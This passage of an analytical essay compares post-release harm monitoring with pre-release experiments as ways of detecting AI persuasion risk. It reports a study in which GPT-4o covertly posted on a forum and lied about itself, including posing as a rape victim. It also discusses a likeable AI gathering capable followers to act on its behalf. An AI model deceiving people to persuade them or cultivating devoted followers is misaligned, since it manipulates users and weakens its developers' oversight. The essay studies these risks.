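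AI companies would also probably notice a large persuasion campaign quickly, many people are not susceptible, and it is hard to turn a false belief into a particular action. For example, an official who responds to a false belief by stopping medication and withdrawing from friends may be of no use to a foreign government.

If RAND is right, the harm monitors can see and the harm they most fear would mostly involve different people. Suppose an adversary targeted 200 officials and succeeded with two, in a year when a chatbot with 500 million users was linked to 50,000 cases of psychosis. The two officials would add 0.004% to the total. A rise in cases among ordinary users could show that the method works, but the lack of a rise would be almost no evidence about whether somebody was using it on officials.

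The best reply is that ordinary people can also confer power, as the followers of dictators have done. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that brings together people who would not otherwise cooperate. Five fairly able people with different skills could accomplish a lot if they trusted one another because they all trusted the AI. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of protests by its users, which shows that a chatbot's admirers can already put pressure on its developer.

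This reply makes ordinary users more relevant to the danger, but not necessarily users who come to harm. The commenter's recruits would be engineers and security experts, who the commenter thinks are surprisingly resistant to emotional attachment to AI. Extremist groups, which the UK AI Security Institute says are using AI to expand recruitment, also want members who can carry out tasks. A happy, capable follower does not complain or go to a hospital, so monitors would do better to track how many users are strongly attached to a chatbot and willing to act on its behalf.

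### Harm reports or experiments?

A persuasion experiment on ordinary volunteers can produce a warning before the public ever uses a model. Harm monitoring starts only after release.

| | Harm monitoring | Experiments before release |
|---|---|---|
| When results arrive | Usually months after release | Before release, if the developer waits for them |
| People exposed by then | Often millions | Usually a few thousand volunteers |
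| Best at detecting | Rare reactions, slow effects and unexpected kinds of harm | Effects on the beliefs and choices of many people |
| Likely to miss | Influence that people don't notice or regret | Rare reactions and the effects of long relationships |

Many cases can accumulate during the delay. At one case per 10,000 users a year, a chatbot with 500 million users would be linked to about 29,000 cases in seven months, roughly the delay before Anthropic published its trend data. By contrast, an experiment with about 1,100 people in each group could probably detect that a new model moves opinions 3 points further than the old one on a 100-point scale, assuming opinion changes have a standard deviation of 25 points. Researchers can recruit that many people online within days.

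Some developers and governments already run such experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) says its manipulation studies are the basis for testing its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and Akbulut and colleagues note that some of their results first appeared in that model's documentation. A speaker in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* explains that automated tests are not enough because software can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but the effect of those arguments depends on the reader, what they already believe and the circumstances.

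Experiments also have a longer record of tracking persuasive capability. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that a 2024 test by Anthropic found Claude 3 roughly as persuasive as human writers, and that a 2025 analysis of seven studies found no significant difference between AI and people. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than experts. Doctors and journalists began describing cases of AI psychosis only in 2025. Experiments and case reports measure different things, so their dates can't be compared exactly, but experiments detected human-level persuasion at least as early as anyone noticed the harm.

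However, experiments may underestimate what a model can do, partly for ethical reasons. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, they ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the model post on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile. In the secret test it lied about itself, for example by posing as a rape victim. The two tests measured success differently, but a company that only lets its model argue honestly with consenting volunteers will not learn how well it persuades by lying.

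Experiments can also overstate the danger. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale outside experiments, although any campaign or intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026) thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that AI's persuasive ability may be harder to turn into real influence. People in an experiment have agreed to sit through a long, fact-filled conversation, and the UK AI Security Institute is unsure how often they would do so by choice.

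*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) uses business behavior as part of its evidence. Industries that depend on persuasion are adopting AI at about the usual rate for office work, and less eagerly than software companies. If AI were already much better than professionals at selling, we would expect sales firms to rush to use it. Linch therefore places AI between the average person and the average professional in real-world persuasion, but between experts and the very best humans in the laboratory.

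Because of this gap, experiments may give a long but imprecise warning. Months or many years could pass between AI beating experts and AI being able to change what large numbers of people do. Harm reports, by contrast, describe real consequences but may arrive when little time is left.

The difference would matter more if capability grew quickly. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI fully automates AI research. If automated research then produced much more persuasive models within a few months, a monitoring system with a seven-month delay could miss the whole change. A company's own staff may also use a new model before the public does, and they include the leaders whom *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* considers the most obvious targets. Researchers can test a model's persuasive power before staff start relying on it, but data about public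 users can't protect staff at that stage.
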